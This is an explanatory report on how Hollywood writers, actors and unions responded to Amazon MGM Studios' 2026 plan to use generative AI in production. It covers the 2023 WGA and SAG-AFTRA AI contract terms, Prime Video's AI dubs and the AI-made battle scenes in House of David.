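# How Hollywood workers responded to Amazon MGM Studios' plans to make films and television with AI

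## Amazon's announcement of February 2026 and the first reactions

On 4 February 2026, Reuters reported that Amazon MGM Studios would use generative AI to make films and series faster and more cheaply. Generative AI is software that learns from many examples and produces new text, images, video or sound. Amazon MGM Studios is Amazon's film and television company and supplies its streaming service, Prime Video. It includes the old Hollywood studio MGM, which Amazon bought in 2022 for $8.5 billion, according to Tech.co's *"Several Hundred" Employees Impacted By Prime Video And MGM Job Cuts*.

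Most of the writers and performers whose work the plan affected belong to one of two unions. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers. SAG-AFTRA represents screen actors, and says its roughly 160,000 members also include stunt performers, dancers, puppeteers and voiceover artists. Both unions negotiate their main contracts with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the big studios and streaming services, including Amazon.

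The Writers Guild (WGA) and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The writers' strike lasted 148 days and the actors' 118, according to Cerys Davies in *2 years after striking, SAG-AFTRA is reentering negotiations for a new contract*. The contracts that ended the strikes were close to expiring when the Amazon news came, the WGA's on 1 May 2026 and SAG-AFTRA's on 30 June. SAG-AFTRA opened talks with the AMPTP on 9 February, five days after the Reuters report.

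### The plan

The Philippine outlet Interaksyon ran the full Reuters article, by Dawn Chmielewski and Greg Bensinger, as *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026). It is based largely on an interview with Albert Cheng, who heads the AI Studio, the unit of Amazon MGM Studios that builds AI production tools. Cheng, a television executive, joined Amazon in 2015 as chief operating officer of its studio and later ran Prime Video in the United States, according to CAPE's profile *Albert Cheng*. In 2025 Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, moved Cheng to the AI job. In a memo about the move, quoted by the trade site IBC, Hopkins wrote of "new tools for our creative partners".

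Cheng described the AI Studio, which started work in August 2025, as a "startup" that follows Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rule that two pizzas should be enough to feed a team. Most of its members were product engineers and scientists, with a smaller creative and business group. The unit planned to open a closed beta in March, for invited companies only, and Amazon expected to have results to share by May.

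The tools are meant to cover what Cheng called "the last mile", the gap between AI products that anyone can buy and the fine control that a director needs. A video generator that makes each shot separately tends to change a face or a costume slightly each time, which is harmless in a ten-second clip but ruins a scene. The output also has to work in the software that editors and effects artists already use. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, was helping to build the system, and Amazon planned to use AI models from several outside suppliers.

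Reuters named three partners. Robert Stromberg, who directed *Maleficent*, has a company called Secret City. Kunal Nayyar, who acted in *The Big Bang Theory*, runs Good Karma Productions. Colin Brady is a former animator at Pixar and the effects house ILM. Amazon's model for the future was its biblical series *House of David*, whose director, Jon Erwin, had combined AI with live-action footage to create battle scenes.

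Cheng told Reuters that Amazon was turning to AI because productions had become so expensive that a studio could make fewer of them and take fewer risks. At about the same time, he also argued for faster production at NATPE, a television industry conference, saying that a big series such as *Fallout* takes 24 months to produce and that viewers drift away between seasons. *Albert Cheng-led division is paying up to £135,000 per year*, in the trade magazine Broadcast, reported those remarks. It also reported, as the Reuters interview had not, that Amazon was advertising for creative executives, on salaries of up to $183,900, to lead "the production of GenAI live-action projects". So the AI Studio was hiring people to make its own AI productions as well as engineers to build tools for other people's.

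### What Amazon promised

Cheng and Amazon gave assurances about the plan in the Reuters interview, at NATPE, in a LinkedIn post and again in March, when Cheng spoke to the news site Axios for *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement*. Some of these assurances are much easier than others for an outsider to check.

1. AI will speed people up and will not replace them. Cheng put this to Reuters as something that "we fundamentally believe", and the thing that AI would not replace was "the innovation and the unique aspects" that humans bring. This is a statement of intent. It sets no number of jobs, and a studio could halve a crew and still maintain that the innovation came from the people who were left. At NATPE Cheng came nearer to talking about workers and called the technology "an enhancement not a replacement" for humans on both sides of the camera, again without a figure.

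2. Writers, directors, actors and character designers will take part at every stage of production. Part of this is checkable, since credits and payrolls show whether a production had a writer or a cast. They do not show how much the writer wrote or whether anyone listened. Nor does the list mention stunt performers, background actors (the extras who fill out a scene) or the crew.

3. Material made with the tools will not end up inside other AI models. This is the most technical of the assurances and in principle the easiest to verify, because Amazon could write it into its contracts with the model suppliers and publish the clause. It has also hardened in the retelling. In the Reuters text Cheng called this protection "essential" to making the AI Studio work, which describes a requirement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon's AI Push Moves into Hollywood's Production Pipeline*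 turned it into a flat statement by Amazon that the material will not be absorbed. In either version it covers only what comes out of the tools. Whose films and performances went into the models in the first place is a separate matter, and the one that performers have complained about most.

4. "We'll always use human writers, actors, directors, heads of departments, among others." Cheng said this to Axios in March, and it is the firmest promise of the set. One Amazon production without a human writer or actor would break it. It still does not say how many.

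5. People will drive the creative process. Axios called the model "creator in the loop" and described it as one in which humans still make the decisions. Cheng's LinkedIn post has artists "driving every aspect of cinematic storytelling". Nobody can test this without knowing who wins when the artist and the studio disagree, and Cheng did not go into that.

The fourth promise is more believable because Cheng gave Axios a reason for it: Amazon needs "human inputs in all parts of the creative process" to protect its copyright. A studio depends on owning its films, so if the law withholds protection from work that no human made, Amazon has a selfish motive to keep humans involved. But copyright requires human authorship, not a particular number of writers, so this motive gives Amazon no reason to employ six writers rather than one.

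Cheng also predicted that the savings would go back into more content, and said Amazon could "fit five movies into what we would typically spend on one".

All of these assurances came in interviews, a conference talk and a social media post. A union can take a studio to arbitration for breaking a contract, but not for an executive's remark to a reporter that turns out to be wrong. The value of Cheng's assurances to performers and writers therefore depended on how many of them would be written into the contracts under negotiation that spring.

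### Who responded in February and March

Few people responded to Amazon's plan by name. A search of press coverage from these two months found no named actor, stunt performer or SAG-AFTRA official responding to the plan itself. The Reuters article quotes no union, and none of the coverage quotes the WGA, though it may have made a statement that reporters did not pick up.

The Independent's *Amazon will use AI to speed up TV and film production* is the Reuters report with no new critics, although its headline adds "despite outcry". Bloomberg Law's bulletin, *Amazon Plans to Use AI to Speed Up TV, Film Production* (2026), only summarises Cheng's comments.

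Reuters cited only one performer as worried, Emily Blunt, and she had not been talking about Amazon. Her remark, from autumn 2025, was about Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer, which is a character made with generative AI that looks like a human actor but copies no particular person. Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch comedian and technologist who runs the production company Particle6, created Norwood. In late September 2025 she told a conference in Zurich that talent agencies were interested in signing the character. Smith (2025), in *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood*, writes that Blunt heard the news when a podcast host from the trade paper *Variety* asked her to read a report about Norwood aloud. Blunt said, "Good Lord, we're screwed," and then begged the agencies to stop.

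Other actors also objected that week. Mara Wilson, the former child star of *Matilda*, asked why nobody had hired one of the living young women whose faces had been used to make Norwood's. Eiza González called the project "horrific and terrifying". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* also lists Melissa Barrera, Simu Liu, Lukas Gage and Nicholas Alexander Chavez among those who spoke out. Van der Velden answered that the character was "a piece of art" and not a replacement for a human being. These reactions show what actors feared four months before the Reuters report. Cheng had proposed nothing like Norwood, and at NATPE he denied any wish to replace human actors.

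The direct reactions to the February plan are two posts on X, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quoted without naming the users. One user wrote that there would be no Hollywood in a few years. The other acknowledged that AI might speed up production and asked "who gets left behind in the process". The article presents the posts as evidence of concern "across the creative community", but it does not show that either user works in film.

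On 27 February, the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a left-wing party publication long hostile to union leaderships, argued that the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was keeping its members uninformed while technology and mergers destroyed their jobs. The article gave a Chinese video generator as its example of the danger but did not mention Amazon's plan.

Performers had criticised Amazon by name two months earlier, over AI dubbing. On 28 and 29 November 2025, Prime Video released AI-generated English and Latin American Spanish voice tracks for several Japanese animated titles, according to the timeline in Anime News Network's *Addressing the Amazon AI Dubs Controversy*. Voice actors are ordinarily paid to do this kind of dubbing. In its first report, Anime News Network listed seven who publicly objected to the dub of the series *Banana Fish*, including Daman Mills, Dawn M. Bennett and Abigail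 Blythe. The rights holders were also unhappy. Asked about the film *No Game, No Life Zero*, Kadokawa said it had not approved an AI dub "in any form", and Sentai Filmworks had not known of one in advance.

Amazon took the English tracks down within days. Mills thanked the company and asked it to do the same for every other language, but the Spanish tracks were still available when the games and culture site Aftermath published its story. The episode later prompted TIME's *Justine Bateman* (2026), in which Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who runs a festival for films made without AI, argued that technology companies' growing reliance on AI in storytelling lowers the quality of the work. Her argument, which was aimed at the dubs, is about as close as a named Hollywood figure came to criticising Amazon in these months.

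The dubs also bear on Amazon's second assurance, because Amazon had released AI performances to the public without voice actors, and at least one rights holder had not agreed. Cheng's promise was about production, and dubbing a finished foreign title differs from producing a new series. Voice actors could still fairly wonder whether "every stage" included their work.

### SAG-AFTRA's silence on Amazon

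In February the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also condemned AI videos made with Seedance 2.0, a generator that turns written instructions into video. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released it in the second week of the month, and users soon shared clips of famous actors and characters, including one of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise. On Thursday 12 February the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the major studios, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale". The next day a SAG-AFTRA spokesperson said that the union "stands with the studios" in condemning the infringement, which included "the unauthorized use of our members' voices and likenesses". The full statement is in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*.

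Nine days after the Reuters report, the union publicly sided with the studios against an AI company by formally condemning Seedance. No comparable statement about Amazon, for or against, has come to light. The press might have missed a line in a members' newsletter, but it would probably have reported a formal condemnation.

An obvious explanation is the media blackout. When talks opened on 9 February, SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP agreed that "neither organization will comment to the media about the negotiations" (quoted in Davies). They kept to it for weeks. In early March they renewed it in a joint statement, which appears in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA, Studios Extend Contract Talks Into Next Week*. When the talks paused in mid-March, they promised to keep respecting it, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA, AMPTP Pause Contract Talks With No Deal*.

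The dates fit this explanation only partly. The Reuters report came out on 4 February, so the union had several days to answer before the blackout began. The agreement also covered the negotiations, not AI itself. The Seedance statement came on the fifth day of the blackout. On 26 March, during the blackout, the union announced that it "strongly supports" the Trump administration's policy framework on AI, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*.

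But unlike ByteDance or the White House, Amazon was one of the companies negotiating with the union, and the use of AI in production was one of the main subjects of the talks. In KQED's *AI One of the Main Sticking Points in Hollywood Labor Talks* (2026), *Variety* reporter Gene Maddaus explained that the 2023 contract dealt with consent and payment for an actor's own likeness but gave little protection against synthetic performers, a gap the union was now trying to close. Almost any public comment on Amazon's AI plan would therefore have been a comment on the negotiations, and a cautious union lawyer would have advised against it, whatever the exact wording of the blackout.

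The union's conduct before the blackout suggests another reason. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025) reported that on 30 September 2025 the union declared itself "opposed to the replacement of human performers by synthetics". It was responding to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, and accused Norwood's makers of training the software on the work of countless performers without permission or payment. That autumn the union's president, Sean Astin, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, criticized Sora 2, the video generator of the AI company OpenAI. Their memo to members, described in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2’s ‘Opt-Out’ Copyright Model*, objected to a system that required copyright owners to ask for their work to be excluded.

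Particle6, OpenAI and ByteDance were not employers in the actors' contract talks, and in each case the union could point to someone whose work or face a company had used without asking. Cheng's plan gave the union no such victim to point to. It described tools, a test and good intentions, and the AI scenes it cited as a model came from a series with a human cast. The lack of a victim probably explains more of the union's silence than the blackout does, although nobody at the union has confirmed either explanation.

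The World Socialist Web Site interpreted the secrecy as a sign that the leadership intended to make concessions. But closed-door bargaining is common in Hollywood, so the secrecy is weak evidence of what Crabtree-Ireland was demanding.

### The layoffs

Reuters reported Amazon's promise to involve writers, directors and actors in every stage, then immediately gave the main reason to doubt the company. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, some of them at Prime Video, in its largest layoff ever. It had cited the successes of AI as one of the reasons.

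The link between the cuts and AI is uncertain because Amazon gave several accounts of it. In June 2025 the chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to staff that efficiency gains from AI would probably shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. On 28 October the company announced 14,000 cuts. In a memo to employees, Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, called "this generation of AI" the most transformative technology since the internet and concluded that Amazon had to be "organized more leanly". TheWrap's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs to Meet ‘This Generation of AI’* quotes both documents.

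Two days later, however, Jassy told investors on a call that the October cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" and blamed the layers of management that fast growth had left behind. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) also includes a warning from the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who thinks companies are under pressure to tell investors they are adopting AI. If he is right, a memo that credits AI for a layoff may be partly meant to impress investors.

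Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in a second round in January 2026. Galetti's memo (Amazon, 2026) is about layers, ownership and bureaucracy and does not mention AI. TheWrap's *Amazon to Cut Another 16,000 Jobs* put the total for the two rounds at 30,000, a figure that had circulated in the press before the October announcement and had then looked too high. The phrase in the Reuters report therefore fairly describes the October memo, but not the January one.

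The layoffs affected corporate staff, not actors or writers. Casts and crews mostly work from one production to the next and aren't counted in head office staff numbers, so Amazon could technically lay off 30,000 office workers and keep every promise Cheng had made. But Amazon announced the layoffs and its AI production plans within a few months of each other, and described the same technology in both. In November 2025, a week after Galetti's first memo, it named the executives who would run live action, animation and business development under Cheng, and said the team would "empower creators". *Amazon adds execs to AI Studios arm*, an article on the trade site C21Media, covered both the memo and the appointments. Reuters did much the same in February. Reporters made the connection in both cases, and no film worker is on record making it in those weeks.

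Production jobs in Los Angeles fell by more than 35 percent between October 2022 and February 2026, according to a Duke University overview of AI in film production. Strikes, productions moving elsewhere and studio cutbacks had caused much of that decline before Amazon had AI Studio. The Ankler's *Fade to Black*, a column on the collapse of film jobs, nevertheless opens with Amazon's plans to automate three quarters of its workforce, most of whom pack and deliver parcels. It treats those plans as a sign of what will happen at the studios in Burbank and Culver City.

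## What writers and actors won in the 2023 strikes

When Cheng gave his voluntary assurances, Amazon already had some binding obligations on AI under the contracts that ended the 2023 strikes. The writers struck on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative deal on 24 September, according to *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. SAG-AFTRA issued its strike order on 13 July and suspended the actors' strike on 9 November.

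The AI rules that writers won were mainly about pay and credit, and those that actors won were mainly about consent. Neither union won a ban on AI, and the actors' leaders had not sought one. They told members in SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* that their goal was to "put guardrails around AI, not wholly ban it".

### The writers' rules

Article 72 of the WGA's agreement with the AMPTP contains all of its AI rules (WGA, 2023). It distinguishes generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, from "traditional AI", the older technology behind computer-generated imagery and visual effects. The two sides agreed that neither kind is a person, so neither can be a "writer", and a studio cannot give ChatGPT a screenwriting credit. They also agreed that nothing either kind produces is "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and stories it protects.

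The more practical worry was pay, because rewriting a screenplay earns a writer less than writing one. Without a rule, a studio could have used AI to generate a clumsy screenplay, called it the first draft and hired a writer to fix it at the rewrite rate. Article 72 prevents this by making the studio ignore the AI text when it works out what it owes the writer. The studio must also tell the writer that AI produced the text.

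In the article's worked example, a company gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The company must pay Writer A at least the minimum for a whole screenplay, plus the supplement that writers earn when they are assigned no material. If the company then hires Writer B to rewrite the result, Writer B earns the rewrite minimum, and Writer A's script counts towards the credit. Similarly, a television writer who turns an AI-generated story into a script earns the fee for both the story and the script. The AI draft also cannot disqualify a writer from "separated rights", which the author of original material keeps and which include payments for sequels.

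The pay rule applies only to AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. A studio could have avoided it by putting an AI story online and then treating it as a published source, like a novel. The companies promised not to publish AI text for the purpose of evading the rule, but the guild would have to prove that purpose.

Writers may use AI if the company agrees, and what they write with it still counts as their own literary material. A company cannot require a writer to write with ChatGPT or a similar program, although it can require the use of software that checks for plagiarism. This protection is limited because the same article of the contract allows a company to give a writer AI-generated text and instruct the writer to work from it.

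Article 72 does not stop a studio from generating scripts with AI. The agreement has staffing rules for television series elsewhere, but the AI article does not require a studio to give an AI-generated script to a writer.

The guild got much less than it wanted on AI training. Its demands had included a rule that scripts written under the contract "can't be used to train AI", as the law firm McGuireWoods noted. Instead, the two sides recorded in the contract that the law was uncertain and that each kept its legal position. A writer who has retained certain rights in a script, or the guild on that writer's behalf, may still argue that those rights cover training AI on the script and that the law does not otherwise permit it. The studios may argue the opposite. The contract neither allowed nor forbade training, and it set no payment for it.

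In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Amazon MGM Studios, urging them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work by AI, according to the WGA's guide *Artificial Intelligence*. The 2026 contract added a requirement that companies notify the guild when they license scripts for training a commercial AI system. Cheng's assurance that material made with Amazon's tools would stay out of other AI models therefore went beyond what Article 72 required of Amazon.

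Each company must also meet with the WGA at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how it uses and plans to use generative AI. Confidentiality agreements can cover these meetings, so the WGA could have known about the AI Studio before Reuters reported on it and been unable to say so, though there is no public evidence either way.

### The actors' rules

Most of the actors' AI terms concern digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's member bulletin *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) describes three types.

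1. An employment-based replica comes from a performer's work on a particular film or series, for example from a scan on set. If the producer uses it in the same production, it must estimate how many days the performer would have worked on those scenes and pay the daily rate for them, as LAist explained before the vote. It also owes residuals, the payments that performers receive when a film or show runs again or reaches a new market. To use the replica in another production, the producer needs new consent and in most cases has to pay again.

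2. An independently created replica appears in a production on which the performer is not otherwise working. The performer may own it and license it to the producer, in which case the two of them negotiate the price.

3. A background actor's replica comes from an extra's work on a production. If a producer uses it to play a principal character, the extra earns pay for the days that the part would have taken, plus residuals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023).

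Extras worried that producers would pay them one day's wages for being scanned, then use the digital replica in place of a week's work without paying them for it. The union answered that producers cannot use a replica to avoid hiring an extra they would otherwise have hired for the week. Producers also cannot count replicas towards the number of union extras they must hire before hiring non-union extras.

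The producer must give a performer at least 48 hours' notice of a scan, or ask at the time of hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The performer's consent must stand out from the rest of the contract, in bold type or capitals for instance, and the performer must sign or initial it separately. It must also include a "reasonably specific" description of what the replica will do. Some members thought that "reasonably" would let producers be vague. The union said it was confident that an arbitrator would insist on a specific description, but in 2023 no arbitrator had yet ruled on the clause.

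The producer owns the replica even with consent rules. SAG-AFTRA compared this to old clips, which the studio also owns but cannot reuse in a new film without asking and paying the actors in them.

The consent requirement has exceptions, some of them large. A studio does not need consent for changes that leave the picture or sound "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Backstage's *Breaking Down the SAG-AFTRA/AMPTP Deal Summary* took this to cover nearly anything done in postproduction, the editing and effects work that follows the shoot. Justine Bateman, who later criticised Amazon's AI dubs, objected that the wording left consent to the studios' interpretation. Dubbing remains under older rules that already permit it. Studios also do not need consent to use independently created replicas in ways the First Amendment protects, such as in satire or historical drama.

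When a performer has died, the producer needs consent from an authorised representative, usually the estate. If the producer cannot find one, it can ask the union, SAG-AFTRA. Members asked why the union should have any say over a dead performer's likeness. The union replied in its bulletin *A.I. Consent* (2024) that without the clause, little would stop a producer who could not reach the estate from going ahead anyway. It also promised to check that the producer had really looked for a representative.

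Consent rules don't work for a synthetic performer like Tilly Norwood, because there is nobody to ask. The 2023 contract requires the producer to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. If a live actor voices the character, the character does not count as synthetic and the voice work falls under the contract. If the character resembles a real performer, the replica rules apply. A producer who builds a face using a particular actor's recognisable eyes, nose, ears or mouth has to bargain with that actor.

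The union told members that without this clause, companies could have replaced every actor without consulting anyone. That is a fair point, but a duty to bargain in good faith does not give the union a veto, because the two sides can bargain honestly and still fail to agree. The union also did not yet know who would receive any money. It knew of no "widespread plan" to use synthetic performers and said its staff would work out a process. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the 2026 contract went further by making producers justify a synthetic performer's "significant additional value", but it did not define that phrase.

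Actors won no ban on training either. SAG-AFTRA said it could not get an outright ban in that round, no other guild had obtained one, and the courts were still deciding the legal question. It said it had kept the same right to object as the WGA, though the contract did not include it.

### One scene under both contracts

Amazon was covered by the WGA's contract for writers, which lists Amazon Studios LLC, Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Pictures and MGM Television Entertainment among its companies. SAG-AFTRA made its deal with the AMPTP, which bargains for Amazon. Both contracts were still in force when Cheng spoke to Reuters. Two of the partners he named, Secret City and Good Karma Productions, are not on the WGA contract's list, although a company can also sign the contract separately.

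Suppose Amazon is making a crime series and needs a flashback that shows a retired detective walking through a crowded market thirty years earlier. The studio wants to use an AI tool to draft the scene, make the lead actor look younger and fill the market with invented shoppers.

If an executive generates four pages of script with AI and gives them to a writer on the show, Article 72 requires the executive to disclose that AI produced them. The pages cannot reduce the writer's fee or claim to credit. The guild does not have to consent, and the writer cannot cite the ban on forced AI use, because the executive has already used the program and is only asking for a rewrite. A writer contracted for the whole script keeps the full script fee. A staff writer on a weekly salary earns the same salary as before and may have less to do.

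A company must disclose AI text only when it gives that text to a writer, so the duty doesn't arise if the executive sends the pages straight to the director. Writers whose old scripts were used to train the program have no claim under Article 72, and the courts will decide whether they have any other claim.

Making the actor younger could fall under two rules. If the production scans the actor and uses the replica to play the flashback, the replica is employment-based. The actor must receive notice of the scan and read a description of the scene, then sign a separate consent. If the scene would have taken two days to shoot, the studio owes two days' pay and residuals. If the actor instead walks through the market on camera and the tool smooths the skin afterwards, the studio will probably argue that the performance remains substantially as recorded. If that is right, the studio needs no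 new consent and owes the actor normal pay for the shoot, with nothing extra for the alteration.

Many edits between these two cases could be disputed. Removing wrinkles sounds like ordinary postproduction. Replacing a frown with a smile changes the acting, but the actor still said the line and stood in the right place. Only a grievance could settle what "substantially" covers, and the studio will usually have finished the shot by then.

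The shoppers aren't copies of real people, so there is no one to ask for consent. If they count as synthetic performers, Amazon must notify SAG-AFTRA and offer to bargain. Any payment would be negotiated in that bargaining, and in 2023 the union had not settled who would receive it. Much depends on what counts as a performer, which was already a practical question after *House of David* used AI in its battle scenes. A stallholder who looks at the detective in close-up would clearly count, but a blurred figure forty metres away is harder to classify, and the union's explanation of the rule sets no threshold of size or visibility.

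Amazon could also scan twenty real extras and multiply them. It would then need each extra's consent, and it could not use the copies to avoid hiring those extras on days when it would otherwise have employed them. Extras who are never called because software generated the whole crowd have no such specific rights and must rely on the union's right to bargain. On paper, at least, a fully generated crowd leaves the studio with fewer obligations to individual workers, which gives it an incentive to do without extras even though the contract was meant to protect them.

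In all three uses, Amazon could keep every one of Cheng's promises that an outsider can check. The series would still have a writer, a lead actor and a director. Amazon would also have the right to generate the first draft if it disclosed that the text was AI-generated, to own the actor's replica if it obtained the actor's signature, and to use no extras in the market scene if it bargained over the generated crowd.

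### Consent as a condition of being hired

SAG-AFTRA members voted on the contract in November and early December 2023. A writer for the entertainment newsletter Puck spent a weekend on Zoom with 200 stunt people and 30 voice actors during the vote and found many of them, perhaps most, deeply frustrated with the AI terms. A key complaint was that consent would be "effectively involuntary", because a producer could ask for it when hiring and give the job to someone else if the performer refused.

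Shaan Sharma, an actor on the union's national board who voted against the deal, told the Los Angeles Times that "consent at the time of employment isn't consent" and called it coercion. Satu Runa, an actor and director in Los Angeles, made the same argument in terms of bargaining power, telling The New Republic that many actors will simply agree when asked on the spot.

The objection applies most strongly to the people who raised it. A star can refuse a scan and probably keep the part, because the producers want that particular face, but a stunt performer often works unrecognised, and the producer can usually find another who will sign. According to TheWrap, Matthew Modine was one of nine members of the 75-seat board who voted no. He expected the contract to lead to job losses, "especially for background and stunt performers". In a statement reported by Brooks Barnes, he added that AI had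 already hurt voice performers financially, because companies were using digital sound-alikes.

SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that a producer could turn away an actor who refused to be scanned, telling members, "The short answer is yes." It argued that producers had always been free to choose whom they hired and were already requiring scans, but less openly. Some had put the permission in the fine print or sent actors to be scanned when they were already on set. Under the new contract, performers would at least find out in advance and could decide whether to take the job.

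Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator, told Fortune (2023) that he considered the critics' concerns "legitimate" but argued that a longer strike would not have given the union more leverage or stopped AI. That claim can't be checked. Fran Drescher, then the union's president, said the important thing was to get some language into the contract, because the union could build on it in later rounds. The union did strengthen the synthetic performer rule in 2026, which is consistent with her argument.

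The reply concedes the critics' main point about hiring. A performer who needs the work gets a warning and a description of how the replica will be used, but can't refuse the scan and keep the job. The consent requirement protects performers more when the studio wants to put the same replica into a different film, because they have already finished the first job and lose only the new fee by refusing. A producer can partly weaken this protection by asking for consent to several productions at once, but must name each film or episode and describe the use in each.

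SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract by 78.33 percent to 21.67 percent on a turnout of 38.15 percent, according to the New York City Central Labor Council's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve 2023 TV/Theatrical Contracts Tentative Agreement*. Roughly 30 percent of eligible members voted yes and 8 percent voted no. Members voted on the whole package, which SAG-AFTRA valued at more than a billion dollars, so a member could vote yes for the money despite disliking the AI terms. The totals do not show how stunt and voice performers voted.

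### Workers outside both contracts

Many of the people whose work AI might replace on an Amazon production belong to neither union. SAG-AFTRA (2023) lists no visual effects artists or animators among its members' occupations, and the WGA contract covers only writing. If Amazon uses AI to generate the crowd in the market scene, it must notify the extras' union, but neither contract protects the effects artist who would have built the crowd by hand.

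Make-up artists and set designers are in a similar position. When Drescher presented the actors' deal, she said that a synthetic world would not need hair and make-up or set designers, and that the actors' discussions would affect those workers' own talks, according to ABC7 News' *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of tentative deal made with studios*. An actor who refuses a digital replica may also protect a make-up artist's job, but the make-up artist has no say in the decision.

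SAG-AFTRA's AI protections cover voice actors in television animation but not the artists who draw and animate the characters. The voice actors have a separate contract, which members ratified in March 2024 after the strike had delayed the talks (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). According to SAG-AFTRA's bulletin *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), they have the same basic protection for replicas of their voices as other actors, plus certain additional rights. Animators who protested over an Amazon series in 2026 could not invoke these protections.

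## The AI battle scenes of House of David, and stunt and background work

Amazon presents *House of David*, a series about the shepherd who killed Goliath and became king of Israel, as an example of good practice with AI. Amazon MGM Studios produces it with Wonder Project, which makes films and series for religious audiences. The first season came out in February 2025 and reached more than 44 million viewers. Jon Erwin, who made his name with Christian films such as *Jesus Revolution*, is the showrunner, the producer in overall creative charge. When he first pitched the series, executives told him to "come up with a smaller idea", he recalled in the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*.

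On 4 February 2026, the day of the Reuters report, Erwin and Cheng appeared together at the NATPE conference in Miami. NATPE Global's *AI in Action* listing described the session as a look at how "cutting-edge technology and human creativity came together" on *House of David*. Cheng's list of the people who would take part in productions left out stunt performers and extras. The series is a useful case for examining what happens to these workers because it has many ancient battle scenes.

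### From a quarry to an army

The second season opens with a 40-minute battle between the Israelites and the Philistines. In April 2025 a reporter watched the crew film it in a rock quarry outside Athens, with performers fighting on foot and on horseback, according to the Manchester Times' *How ‘House of David’ Showcases Major ‘Transformation’ After Goliath Slaying*. In TV Insider's *‘House of David’*, Jon Gunn, who created the series with Erwin, credited horse specialists, stunt performers and choreographers, and spoke of "two solid weeks" on the battlefield.

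Erwin and his suppliers have mostly described the AI work in separate pieces. Put together, their accounts suggest that a shot of David facing a huge army would go roughly like this:

1. The crew films the live action. Michael Iskander, who plays David, stands in the quarry with however many soldiers and horses the budget allows. Erwin compared this footage to "the hand inside a puppet", with the digital world around the actor as the puppet, in an interview with Wired that TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2* summarises.

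2. An artist uses an image generator to make a still picture of the larger scene, with the rest of the valley and thousands more soldiers. Vu Technologies (2025), which supplied equipment for the second season, said that the team generated material from reference photographs of the first. That would help the new scenery match the old.

3. Another program, which Erwin calls an "up-res" tool, raises the resolution of the picture so that it holds up on a large television.

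4. A video generator makes the still picture move. The second season used Gen-3 Alpha, made by the AI company Runway, for this.

5. Effects artists combine the generated footage with the live action. On the first season they did this kind of work in standard programs such as Nuke and After Effects, according to mxdwn, an entertainment site. They also have to make each shot match the ones before and after it, which Erwin called "the hard part".

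Erwin learned about the tools from his production designer. At first he used them only for previsualisation, making rough pictures to show the crew what a scene should look like, but then he found he could sharpen some of them enough to broadcast. The first big result was a sequence about Goliath's origins in the sixth episode of season 1. Actors performed in front of green screens, and AI supplied the rain, the mountains and a host of winged angels. Erwin told Runway that the sequence took a couple of weeks instead of four or five months, and that "in minutes, you can have an army of 10,000". Runway published the interview to advertise its product, which is a reason for some caution about the figures, but Erwin has described similar savings to reporters.

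### Counting the shots and the money

The second season used roughly five times as many AI shots as the first, although sources differ on the counts. For season 1, mxdwn reported 72, based on an interview Erwin gave to *Variety*. Erwin said 73 at NATPE, according to Chattaway in *Newsbites*, a newsletter about films and series based on the Bible. *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*, a class blog post from the Allard School of Law, also gives 73, out of 850 visual effects shots that season, so AI played a part in fewer than one in eleven.

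Erwin said season 2 had "upwards of 350" AI shots, while TheWrap reported between 350 and 400 AI "images" and the Miami Herald reported 400 shots. *Adobe Acquires Invoke.ai + Launches Custom Model Service*, an episode of the trade podcast Denoised, advertised a discussion of 253 AI shots in the series without specifying a season. That figure matches none of these counts. It may have been an early count, or the hosts may have used a narrower definition.

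None of the counts shows how many AI shots contained artificial people, or how many extras and stunt performers the production would otherwise have hired for those shots. This omission matters more than the differences between the counts. A shot with a generated cloud behind real horsemen counts the same as one with a generated army.

The cost is even less certain. Jeff Thomas, a filmmaker who specialises in generative AI and directed two episodes of season 2, told the Miami Herald that each episode cost less than $5 million. Studios had expected a series on that scale to cost $12 million to $15 million an episode. If both figures are right, Amazon and Wonder Project saved at least $56 million over the eight episodes. But Erwin declined to disclose the budgets, and nobody has worked out how much of the saving came from AI and how much from other choices, such as casting a lead actor who had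 never been in front of a camera.

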